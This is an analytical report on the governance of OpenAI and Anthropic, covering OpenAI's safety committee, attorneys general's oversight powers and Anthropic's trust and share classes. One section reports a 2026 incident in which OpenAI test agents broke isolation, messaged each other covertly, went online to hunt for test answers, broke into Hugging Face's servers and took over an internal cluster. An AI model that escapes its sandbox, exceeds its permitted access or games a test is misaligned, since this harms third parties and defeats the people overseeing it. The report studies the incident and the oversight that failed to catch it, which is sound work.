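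The memorandum counts everything the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) decides in that role as a safety issue, but does not define the term further. If the company had to divide scarce computing power between a new product and safety research, its directors could call this a budget decision and weigh profits, or a safety decision and ignore them. The coalition regretted that the rule against weighing profits does not explicitly extend to other matters on which the mission and profits can conflict, such as lobbying.

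The SSC is a committee of the Foundation's board, not the company's. It can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. A September 2024 board resolution describes the committee's mandate more fully, but OpenAI had not published it when the coalition wrote in November 2025.

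The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board, but he can attend all board and board committee meetings. He receives the information directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety. The outside directors who learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter had no comparable promise. But Kolter's right covers only information that reaches the company's board, so if executives keep a test result from the directors, he has no automatic right to see it.

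The company must also give the Foundation reasonable access to its research, models and employees, free of charge, when the Foundation needs them for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could presumably use this access to have its own experts test a model, if it knows what to ask for.

### The California memorandum: other commitments

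OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation and must publish the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles separate from its legal charter. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the document "one of the key concessions". The coalition also welcomed it, but noted that the promise would be legally binding only if it were in the company's certificate of incorporation.

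The memorandum also requires a majority of the company's directors to be independent, meaning that they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The board itself decides who meets this test, so the directors control how strictly it is applied.

OpenAI Group must report publicly on its progress toward the mission at least once a year, which is more than the Delaware statute requires. Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with Bonta's office twice a year, and the company's senior executives must be available every quarter. The first public report was nearly due when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September 2026.

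### What the attorneys general can block, learn and enforce

Under the memorandum, Bonta cannot veto any of OpenAI's decisions. His strongest procedural right is to 21 days' written notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control of the company, a change to its mission, a charter amendment that removes or materially reduces the rights of Class N stock, or a move of either headquarters out of California. If the notice omits any material facts, it counts as unfiled and the 21 days do not begin. Bonta can hire experts to review the transaction and charge the Foundation for them.

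The memorandum refers to his "making the determination" after such a review, but gives the determination no legal effect. If the Foundation goes ahead over his objection, he has to ask a court to stop it, and three weeks is a short time to prepare a case. He can veto only the memorandum's termination, which needs the written consent of both sides.

On other matters he is entitled only to information. The Foundation must tell him in advance about material changes to the SSC's authority, but the memorandum does not specify how many days in advance. He also receives the contract that gives the committee its approval right, along with any material amendments to it. The memorandum does not require OpenAI to tell him about individual model releases, so he might learn of a dangerous release only at a quarterly meeting, from an employee or from the press.

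California's attorney general can take disputes over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Some breaches would be easy to prove, such as a missing annual report or a chair of the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) who joins the company's board. He can also use his power over charities to sue the Foundation's directors for neglecting its mission. The coalition argues that this would cover an SSC that allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. That case would be much harder to win, since the directors could answer that they had considered the evidence and judged the model safe enough.

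Delaware's conditions largely repeat California's. They mainly add a second official who can go to court, because Delaware law has the attorney general represent a nonprofit's beneficiaries. Jennings's office also describes the notice it expects more broadly, as covering "significant changes in corporate governance", although the coalition treats the two states' notice terms as equivalent. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* notes that both attorneys general made their non-objection depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court.

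### If the Foundation sold its shares and then gave up Class N

The Foundation's ownership and its control are separate. The table uses the shareholdings at the October 2025 closing to show a hypothetical case in which the Foundation first sells its entire 26% stake to many different investors and later gives up its Class N stock.

| | Today | After the sale | After giving up Class N |
|---|---|---|---|
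| Who appoints the directors? | The Foundation | The Foundation | Probably the ordinary voting shareholders |
| Who can remove them? | The Foundation, or two-thirds of shareholders within the yearly limit | The same, but the Foundation has no ordinary votes to resist with | Probably the ordinary voting shareholders |
| Does the company need the six approvals? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What notice does the memorandum require before this step? | – | None | Probably 21 days |

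The Foundation would still control the board after selling its shares. In *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, Bracy (2026) warns investors that a body legally bound to put the mission before the share price could control the company without owning any of its equity. She wrote the piece with Orson Aguilar for EyesOnOpenAI, a different coalition of more than 50 organisations. The sale might help the mission, because the Foundation would no longer lose money on its shares by delaying a model.

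The Foundation would also lose some protection. Other shareholders could reach two-thirds without Microsoft, so they could more easily remove directors they considered too cautious. The Foundation could no longer sue over the company's balancing duty, since it would own less than 2% of the shares. None of the four events that require 21 days' notice would have occurred, but Bonta could still ask whether the Foundation had received a fair price, as part of his ordinary duty to protect charitable assets.

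The memorandum leaves the decision to give up Class N to the Foundation's board. It does not specify who would then appoint the company's directors, but under Delaware's usual rule the shareholders with voting stock would elect them. Whether the Foundation must give notice depends on how it gives up the stock. A charter amendment that cancelled its rights would clearly require 21 days' notice. If it surrendered the stock instead, Bonta would argue that it was consenting to a change of control. The Foundation might reply that control had passed to nobody in particular, and the memorandum does not define "change of control". The Foundation would find it harder to avoid giving notice under Delaware's broader wording.

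After that, some of the state's rights might lapse without anyone repealing them. The Foundation must notify the state before consenting to a change in the company's mission, but the company would no longer need that consent. Shareholders and directors could also amend the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions. The SSC's approval right might last longer, because it comes from a separate contract and the memorandum does not tie it to Class N. If the contract's terms allow it, the Foundation could then still veto unsafe releases even though it no longer chose the company's directors.

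Bonta or Jennings could try to prevent all this by suing the Foundation's directors for breach of their duty to the mission. The directors would have to explain how giving up control served humanity, which would be difficult if they had received nothing in return.

### The coalition's objections and OpenAI's replies

The coalition Not For Private Gain considers the final deal a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to the charity's mission. One of its main objections is that the Foundation and OpenAI Group have almost the same board. When the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, sat on both boards. Kolter sat only on the Foundation's, and one other director was to leave the company's board within a year. The coalition argues that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to appoint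 and dismiss them is "effectively meaningless", since they would be supervising themselves. Class N stock would then mostly protect them from large shareholders such as Microsoft.

OpenAI replies that shared directors "avoid fragmented governance" and keep the mission and commercial success together. The attorneys general accepted the overlap but required annual training for these directors on their duties to each board. The overlap may do limited harm on safety decisions, at least on paper, because directors must put the mission first on both boards. But their duties differ on a merger or a sale of the Foundation's shares, and the same people would be deciding for both sides.

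Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The board arguably tried to do so when it dismissed Altman in 2023, but of the four directors who voted to dismiss him, only D'Angelo remains on the board.

The other main objection concerns the profit cap. Under the old structure, the nonprofit reportedly owned about 2% of the for-profit but was entitled to all profits above the caps. If AGI proved as lucrative as OpenAI's founders thought possible, that right could have been worth far more than an ordinary stake. OpenAI answers that the Foundation now owns 26%. The stake reportedly under discussion in January 2025 was worth $30 billion, which the coalition estimates at 9–19% of the company. The Foundation also has a warrant,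 a right to receive more shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. OpenAI says the stake and the warrant together could make the Foundation the largest long-term beneficiary of the company's success.

Outsiders cannot tell which arrangement is worth more to the charity. When the coalition assessed the deal, OpenAI had not disclosed the details of the caps or how many shares the charity could get through the warrant. The old right to profits above the caps would have paid most if one company earned extraordinary profits from AGI, which was the case the founders cared about. In a more competitive market, profits might never have reached the caps, and the 26% stake would probably be worth more.

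The warrant also gives the Foundation a reason to want rapid growth. The warrant's payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years, and the coalition fears that this could bias the SSC toward releasing models when it should wait. SSC members must ignore shareholders' financial interests in safety decisions, but the Foundation could argue that money for its own charitable work is part of the mission.

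## OpenAI's safety committee and the Hugging Face incident

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) formally has the power to stop OpenAI from releasing a model. Its chair has testified that it has delayed models more than once. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test. Employees had seen warning signs since May, and OpenAI has not said publicly whether anyone told the committee about them.

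### Delays at the committee's request

The best evidence that the committee acts comes from its chair, Zico Kolter, who testified in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which Kolter said the SSC had twice "formally requested a delay of models". He said its members had also delayed models many other times by asking for more information before their final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

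This sworn testimony describes a committee that sees evidence before a model's release. But the public does not know when or why the committee asked for the delays. Some may predate the restructuring, because the committee has had a mandate since 2024.

It is unclear why managers have not pushed back. They may respect the committee's authority, or its requests may so far have been easy to meet. Spending a week collecting test results is easier than holding back a finished model while a competitor releases one, and there is no public case of the committee forcing OpenAI to do the latter.

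Kolter's examples all concern the last step before a release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rules for models with dangerous capabilities, an employee group called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and the SSC oversees these decisions. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the chief executive or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC therefore has an obvious moment to intervene before a release. Its mandate also covers model development, but months of training and testing can pass without such a moment.

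### The break-in

Hugging Face runs an online platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit security flaws. For the tests, it had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products use, so that it could measure the models' full abilities. The models worked as agents, carrying out long tasks on their own. They were supposed to work separately and without open access to the internet, but they found ways to communicate, got online and looked for the test answers on Hugging Face's servers.

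Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on dozens of those servers, obtained internal credentials and copied four private code repositories. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Not For Private Gain, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. In the following days agents also gained administrator control of a research cluster inside OpenAI. The company reported no effect on its customers' data. The break-in did not improve the agents' scores, because they had misunderstood how OpenAI graded the test.

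OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the episode a "warning shot" about losing control of AI systems. Models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests, but Not For Private Gain attributes those cases to an outside vendor's configuration mistakes. OpenAI's agents had to break through their isolation themselves, which they did by finding previously unknown flaws.

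Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so the power the committee is known to have used, a veto over releases, would not have applied.

### Warnings from May to July

OpenAI's published findings show that its staff had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who is known to have noticed | Response |
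|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team | No known escalation |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about agents in a cybersecurity test | On-call responders | They advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 4–5 July | The agents' activity knocked out an internal service | Security responders | They took the service offline and closed the routes they knew of |
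| 7 July | – | – | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July | Agents regained internet access and began exchanging messages again | Nobody, as far as is known | None |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's security team | Hugging Face contained the attack and announced it on 16 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network | OpenAI's security team | OpenAI began stopping the tests |

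On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in, a week after it ended and four days after Hugging Face announced it. The company disclosed its involvement the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out about the break-in. The company credits its own alert of 19 July. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, states that by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it of the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company was already investigating when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed credentials, and it made the connection after that first contact. On either account, OpenAI did not notice the break-in while it was happening.

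California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI responds that it had tested the isolation, and that the agents got through by combining previously unknown flaws. That is a reasonable defence of the first escape, in May, but a poor one of the decision to resume testing on 7 July. By then responders knew that agents had taken over an internal service. They fixed the flaws they had found, and the tests restarted within two days.

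OpenAI also had a monitoring system that reads the reasoning models write out as they work. It already used the system on many training runs, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### What the committee was told

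OpenAI's statements about the SSC's role in the incident cover only the period after its discovery. On 21 July the company wrote that it was "regularly briefing" the committee on new restrictions in its research systems and their effects. Three days later, a spokesperson said the committee was overseeing the company's review, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). On 28 July OpenAI promised to go through the finished review with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group. The summary it published in August doesn't mention the committee, so it's unclear what the members concluded or whether they asked for any changes.

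Not For Private Gain found no public information about what the committee knew earlier, including whether it had heard about the messages in May, the alert in June or the decision to resume testing in July.

The committee probably did not hear about the agents' messages in time. According to OpenAI, on-call responders identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but even the leaders handling the July outage did not know about it. Since the information did not pass from one group of security staff to another, it is unlikely to have reached a committee of part-time directors. Kolter's right to information covers only what the company's directors receive, and they may have received nothing.

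If the committee had known, it could presumably have required OpenAI to keep the tests off after 5 July. Its contract with the company gives it the right to approve actions relating to safety and security, but the contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether that right covers restarting an internal test.

The coalition rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with the rule that the company's directors must consider only the mission in safety decisions, and cites the incident as a reason. The evidence for a breach is weak, because the rule binds directors and no director is known to have made any of the decisions in the table. The incident better illustrates how far removed an on-call engineer is from the board, and a rule about how directors weigh safety against profit has no effect on a decision that never reaches them.

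Employees could close some of that distance by going to the committee directly. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, addressed their open letter to the committee, among others. Two of the three had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people working on safety "see risks before anyone else" and that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. If they are right that former colleagues are afraid, the committee is losing information that does not pass through managers.

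### Part-time members and borrowed staff

The committee's members are directors who do the work part-time. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring, and the hires it has announced are for grant-making and general operations. As of September, it still had no chief executive.

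At the Musk trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research. He indicated that it did not, explaining that the company is the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety", while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". It makes sense for the company to run the tests, because a charity could hardly duplicate a leading developer's laboratories. But Taylor's description leaves out the committee, whose job is to check whether the company ensures safety.

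The safety committee can draw on OpenAI Group's employees, because OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs. The agreement that sets out this support is not public. These employees can explain test results or run new tests, but they report to the managers whose decisions the committee is reviewing and may hesitate to volunteer bad news.

OpenAI has lost some of the people the committee might have consulted. Its head of safety systems announced his departure days before the break-in. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical assessment published a year after the restructuring, counts four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved over roughly two years. The last was the Preparedness team, which OpenAI closed shortly before the incident.

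### Paul Christiano joins the committee

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board and to the SSC. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer. His appointment came about six weeks before the attorneys general's deadline for having a second director, besides Kolter, who sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's.

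OpenAI met it by enlarging the Foundation's board. In early July 2026, seven of the Foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board. Later that month, two bank chief executives, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, joined both boards. With Christiano, the Foundation has eleven directors, nine of whom also direct the company. The share who serve only the Foundation has risen from an eighth to just under a fifth, but the number who serve on both boards has also risen.

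OpenAI defends the overlap, but Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that directors who sit on both boards may find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The two directors who serve only the Foundation are both on the SSC, so the committee is probably more independent than the board that created it. On the full Foundation board, however, the other nine directors could outvote them.

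*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move during an uproar over safety. The timing fits, but Christiano is an odd choice for a company that only wants to reassure the public. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor the industry in general was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. California's complaint, which names the Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, contains a sentence on loss of control identical to one in his statement.

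Christiano can also judge technical evidence about misaligned models himself, which should make the committee less dependent on managers' explanations. But one more part-time member cannot investigate dozens of incidents, and according to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Christiano described his fellow committee members as taking the dangers seriously. He also wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's practices by joining, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behaviour and results they can verify.

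### Directors' business interests

Before Christiano joined, Not For Private Gain counted six of the Foundation's ten directors as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Four run companies that use OpenAI's models: Taylor (Sierra, a chatbot builder), Adam D'Angelo (Quora), Vélez (Nubank) and Vince (BNY). A fifth, Adebayo Ogunlesi, is connected to a $30 billion fund for AI data centres through his firm, Global Infrastructure Partners.

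The sixth is Sam Altman, who has by far the largest known interests. He holds stakes worth more than $2 billion in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. About $1.7 billion of this is in Helion Energy, a nuclear fusion company that has been negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also own shares in the chipmaker Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring agreements.

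These ties could affect different decisions. A director with a stake in a supplier gains when OpenAI buys more chips or power, and a long pause in training might reduce those purchases. A customer wants good models at a good price, but a bank may also suffer if a model skilled at hacking is released too early, so Vélez's and Vince's interests do not all favour speed. No public evidence shows that a business interest changed any director's vote on safety.

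OpenAI presents the experience behind these ties as an advantage. Taylor said that Vélez and Vince had "used technology to reshape financial services" and that their experience would matter as OpenAI served more businesses (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). The company can also point out that Altman is the only director who works for it. But the board decides which directors count as independent, and OpenAI has not disclosed the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Outsiders therefore cannot check, for example, whether the policy would bar a director who owns Cerebras shares from voting on a Cerebras contract.

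### Pauses in training and new rules

On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. The pause covered reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and learns from rewards for success. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites as reasons for its decisions the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's own rules. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The new controls, which rely heavily on AI models to monitor other models, add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

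OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached the Critical level, the first of its models to do so. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards for such a model, because its published rules did not yet include any for that level.

Some of the new rules address what went wrong in June and July. OpenAI promised clearer instructions on when staff must escalate a concern, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Responders now have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the most serious kind is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under such a rule, the responders on 27 June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

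The agents' isolation nevertheless failed again. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access. This was a much stronger reaction than in July, when OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. The pause is better evidence of a change than any written policy, since it interrupted the company's most valuable work for 11 days.

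During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. The aviation and nuclear power industries already use them. OpenAI wrote that it should have documentation of this kind before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, but that it was still working toward full safety cases.

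By 18 November, when OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, it had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the job stops automatically, and an order to halt a research job takes effect within 35 seconds, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). The research model behind the Hugging Face break-in had not reached either review, so the isolation and the automatic stop are the measures most likely to prevent a repeat.

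OpenAI's August account of its reforms gives the SSC no role in stopping or restarting a run. It also leaves unclear whether the committee asked for the pause or was only told about it. This matters if the company later wants to relax its rules, because managers would need the committee's agreement to withdraw a safeguard it had required, but could withdraw one they had adopted voluntarily unless the committee objected.

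### The first annual report

OpenAI Group's first annual report on its progress toward the mission was due in late October 2026, a year after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain found no such report in early September, and none appears to have been published by early December, so there is still no official public account of the committee's first year.

The coalition had asked OpenAI to use the report to explain when the committee had delayed a model, what it had heard about the incidents before July, and how much money, staff and access to technology it receives. The coalition also wanted to know whether the committee had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. OpenAI could meet the memorandum's basic requirement without answering any of these questions. Because the company writes the report, even a detailed one would be the managers' account of the committee that oversees them.

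Without the report, outsiders have to rely on assessments such as the coalition's own, which covers twenty commitments in the restructuring agreements. The coalition rates OpenAI as compliant with five, including the committee's power to require safety measures, for which it relies on Kolter's testimony. It rates three as potentially breached: the rule that only the mission counts in safety decisions, the independence of the company's directors, and the resources the company gives the Foundation. It presumes compliance with eight others, including the committee's contractual approval right, mostly because it has seen no sign of a breach.

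## Anthropic's trust, its founders' share and its stock-market listing

Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), a body of up to five people with no financial stake in the company, which elects four of the seven directors. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, the trust cannot halt a model's release. In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq under a charter that gives its seven co-founders a majority of the general shareholder vote. The founders and employees can together overrule the trust, so it is better protected against outside investors than against the people who run the company.

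### Why Anthropic created a trust

Public benefit corporation status lets directors weigh safety against profit, but only shareholders can elect, remove or sue them. In a 2023 statement, Anthropic argued that this pushes directors to favour shareholders' financial interests. It expected AI to do unusually large harm to people outside the company, from economic disruption to threats to humanity. It therefore created what it called "a different kind of stockholder", which votes for directors but earns nothing from the company's profits.

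The LTBT is a purpose trust under Delaware law, which means it serves a stated aim rather than named beneficiaries. It shares Anthropic's aim of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trustees must use their powers to make Anthropic balance shareholders' returns against this aim and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's rule for safety decisions is stricter because its directors may consider only the mission.

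Anthropic first planned a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" in 2021, in the documents for its first large funding round. In 2023 it replaced the committee with the trust, which received a special class of shares, Class T. The number of directors the trust could elect was to grow over time and as Anthropic raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. The increase was gradual because Anthropic thought a young company worked best with few people to consult, and wanted time to correct mistakes in an untested design. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), the trust has had the right to elect four of the seven directors since February 2026.

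### Who chooses the trustees

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, who chairs the trust; Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute; Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, a charity; Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures, another charity; and Paul Christiano, who later joined OpenAI's safety committee.

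Trustees now choose their own successors by majority vote and serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit. They make appointments "in consultation with Anthropic", according to the company's January announcement of a new trustee (Anthropic, 2026). According to the final prospectus, the document that describes a company to new investors, they must also notify the board's Nominating and Governance Committee in advance. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee, so management learns of each appointment before it takes effect. The notice gives managers time to argue against a candidate, but no power to veto one.

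Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who proposed a federal charter for AI developers, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five people for such a role is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in selecting the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

One trustee's departure lends some support to those doubts. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). There is no evidence that the prospect of the job affected his decisions as a trustee. But a trustee who hopes to work for Anthropic has a reason to avoid quarrels with its managers, and a waiting period between the two roles would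 reduce that concern.

Shah is the only original trustee left. The others in October were Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. The fifth seat was vacant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the trust as a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. The current membership supports that description, since Christiano was a specialist in AI alignment and none of the four trustees has a comparable background. Stubbs can probably judge technical evidence in general, but he and the other trustees would need help to dispute an Anthropic researcher's claim that a particular model is safe.

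### What the trust can and cannot do

The trust's strongest power is to elect and remove directors. It also advises the board and management, and it must receive notice before certain major actions. Under the charter in force before the listing, these actions included transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). An earlier version required five calendar days' notice before a transfer of stock with at least half the voting power, according to AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The trustees could use those days to ask the directors to stop a transfer, or to replace directors who refused.

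Anthropic stated in its filing for the listing that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Trustees do not approve individual models, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it expected them to focus on extreme events and long-range risks. It is unclear whether even the board must approve a dangerous model. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that directors make such decisions.

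Suppose Anthropic's managers want to release a model that the trustees consider dangerous. The trustees would first have to find out about it, perhaps through their advisory role, from a director, or from outside evaluators such as METR, which has access to the company. They could then advise against the release and ask the directors to stop it. If the directors refused, the trustees could replace up to four of them, and the new directors could outvote the other three, halt the release and dismiss the chief executive. The trustees would probably take such a drastic step over one product only if they thought the danger was extreme.

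If the model came out anyway, the trust could not sue over the directors' balancing duty, because it owns only one share.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its listing documents in June 2026. In August, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported a plan to give the founders extra votes for the first time, to protect them from pressure by outside shareholders. In September, Anthropic asked shareholders to approve the change, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*.

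The public prospectus followed on 26 October. A report in The Register, which Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes, called the result "a startlingly complex governance structure". Anthropic amended the document on 2 November and published the final version later that month. The division of votes did not change. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of shares:

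| Class | Who holds it | Share of profits? | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other ordinary shareholders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
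| T | The trust (one share) | No | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |

Anthropic's Class N shares keep large investors out of most votes. They are unrelated to OpenAI's Class N shares, which give the OpenAI Foundation control of the board.

The founders' single share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, so selling more stock to the public cannot dilute their majority. The number of votes attached to the share changes with the number of Class A shares. With 1,000 Class A shares, it would carry 1,000 × 50.1 ÷ 49.9, or about 1,004 votes. With 2,000, it would carry about 2,008.

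The founders have more than 50.1% of the votes because they also own Class A shares. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts their holdings at about 240 million shares each, together roughly 9% of the company. Their share of the vote also rises when other shareholders don't vote. If the holders of only 700 of the 1,000 Class A shares voted, the founders' special share would carry 1,004 of 1,704 votes, or 59%.

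Each founder has promised to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If all seven did so, their combined stake would fall to about 2% of the company, but Class F would still carry 50.1% of the vote. With less money in the company, the founders might find it easier to delay a profitable model, but they would also lose less if they ran the company badly, and other shareholders could not vote them out.

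### Who elects each director

Anthropic's board had seven seats both before and after the listing, but investors lost the right to fill one of them. The table combines loops's account of the old board with the arrangements in a draft prospectus that Reuters saw in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* describes those arrangements.

| Director | Who filled the seat before the listing | Who fills it now |
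|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive | Common shareholders | Class F and Class A together |
| Daniela Amodei, president and chair | Common shareholders | Class F and Class A together |
| Yasmin Razavi before the listing; no name in the September draft | Preferred shareholders, who had invested in funding rounds | Class F and Class A together |
| Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix | The trust | The trust |
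| Chris Liddell, former White House official | The trust | The trust |
| Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis | The trust | The trust |
| Vacant in early October | The trust | The trust |

Class F has a majority by itself, so the founders decide who fills the first three board seats whenever they agree. They cannot use that majority to fill the other four seats, which the trust chooses.

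One weak point in the trust's majority is that, according to Zinner, one of its four seats is subject to an additional approval requirement. If someone outside the trust could withhold that approval indefinitely, the trust alone would control only three seats, the same number as the founders.

The other weak point is a board seat left vacant when Jay Kreps, a director the trust had appointed, resigned in May 2026, and loops found it still empty in early October. The trust's appointees were then three of six directors. The trust had the right to a majority but had not filled the seat that would have given it one. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive could break a tie if he was a director and had no conflict of interest, so on most questions Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken a tie in management's favour.

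Anthropic is a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, meaning that one holder or group has more than half the votes for directors. In Anthropic's case this is the trust, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Controlled companies do not need a nominating committee of independent directors, and Anthropic uses this exemption to let Daniela Amodei serve on its nominating committee. This lets her take part in searches for new directors and learn in advance about new trustees. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption because of the trust's power, but the exemption has given management a larger role in appointments.

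### When founders disagree or leave

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. They own the Class F share through the Founder LLC and decide by majority how to vote it. If they cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally split in the same proportions as the Class A votes.

Suppose three founders favour a proposal, three oppose it and one abstains. If Class A shareholders vote 600 to 400 in favour, about 602 of Class F's votes count for the proposal and 402 against. The proposal passes by 60% to 40%, as it would have without Class F. Outside shareholders can therefore decide a general vote only when the founders are divided. Founders who were losing an internal argument could gain by preventing a majority among the founders, if they expected other shareholders to agree with them.

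Class F disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Until then the share carries the same weight, so power becomes more concentrated as founders leave. Four must agree while all seven remain, but if only three were left, two could direct a majority of the general vote at a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

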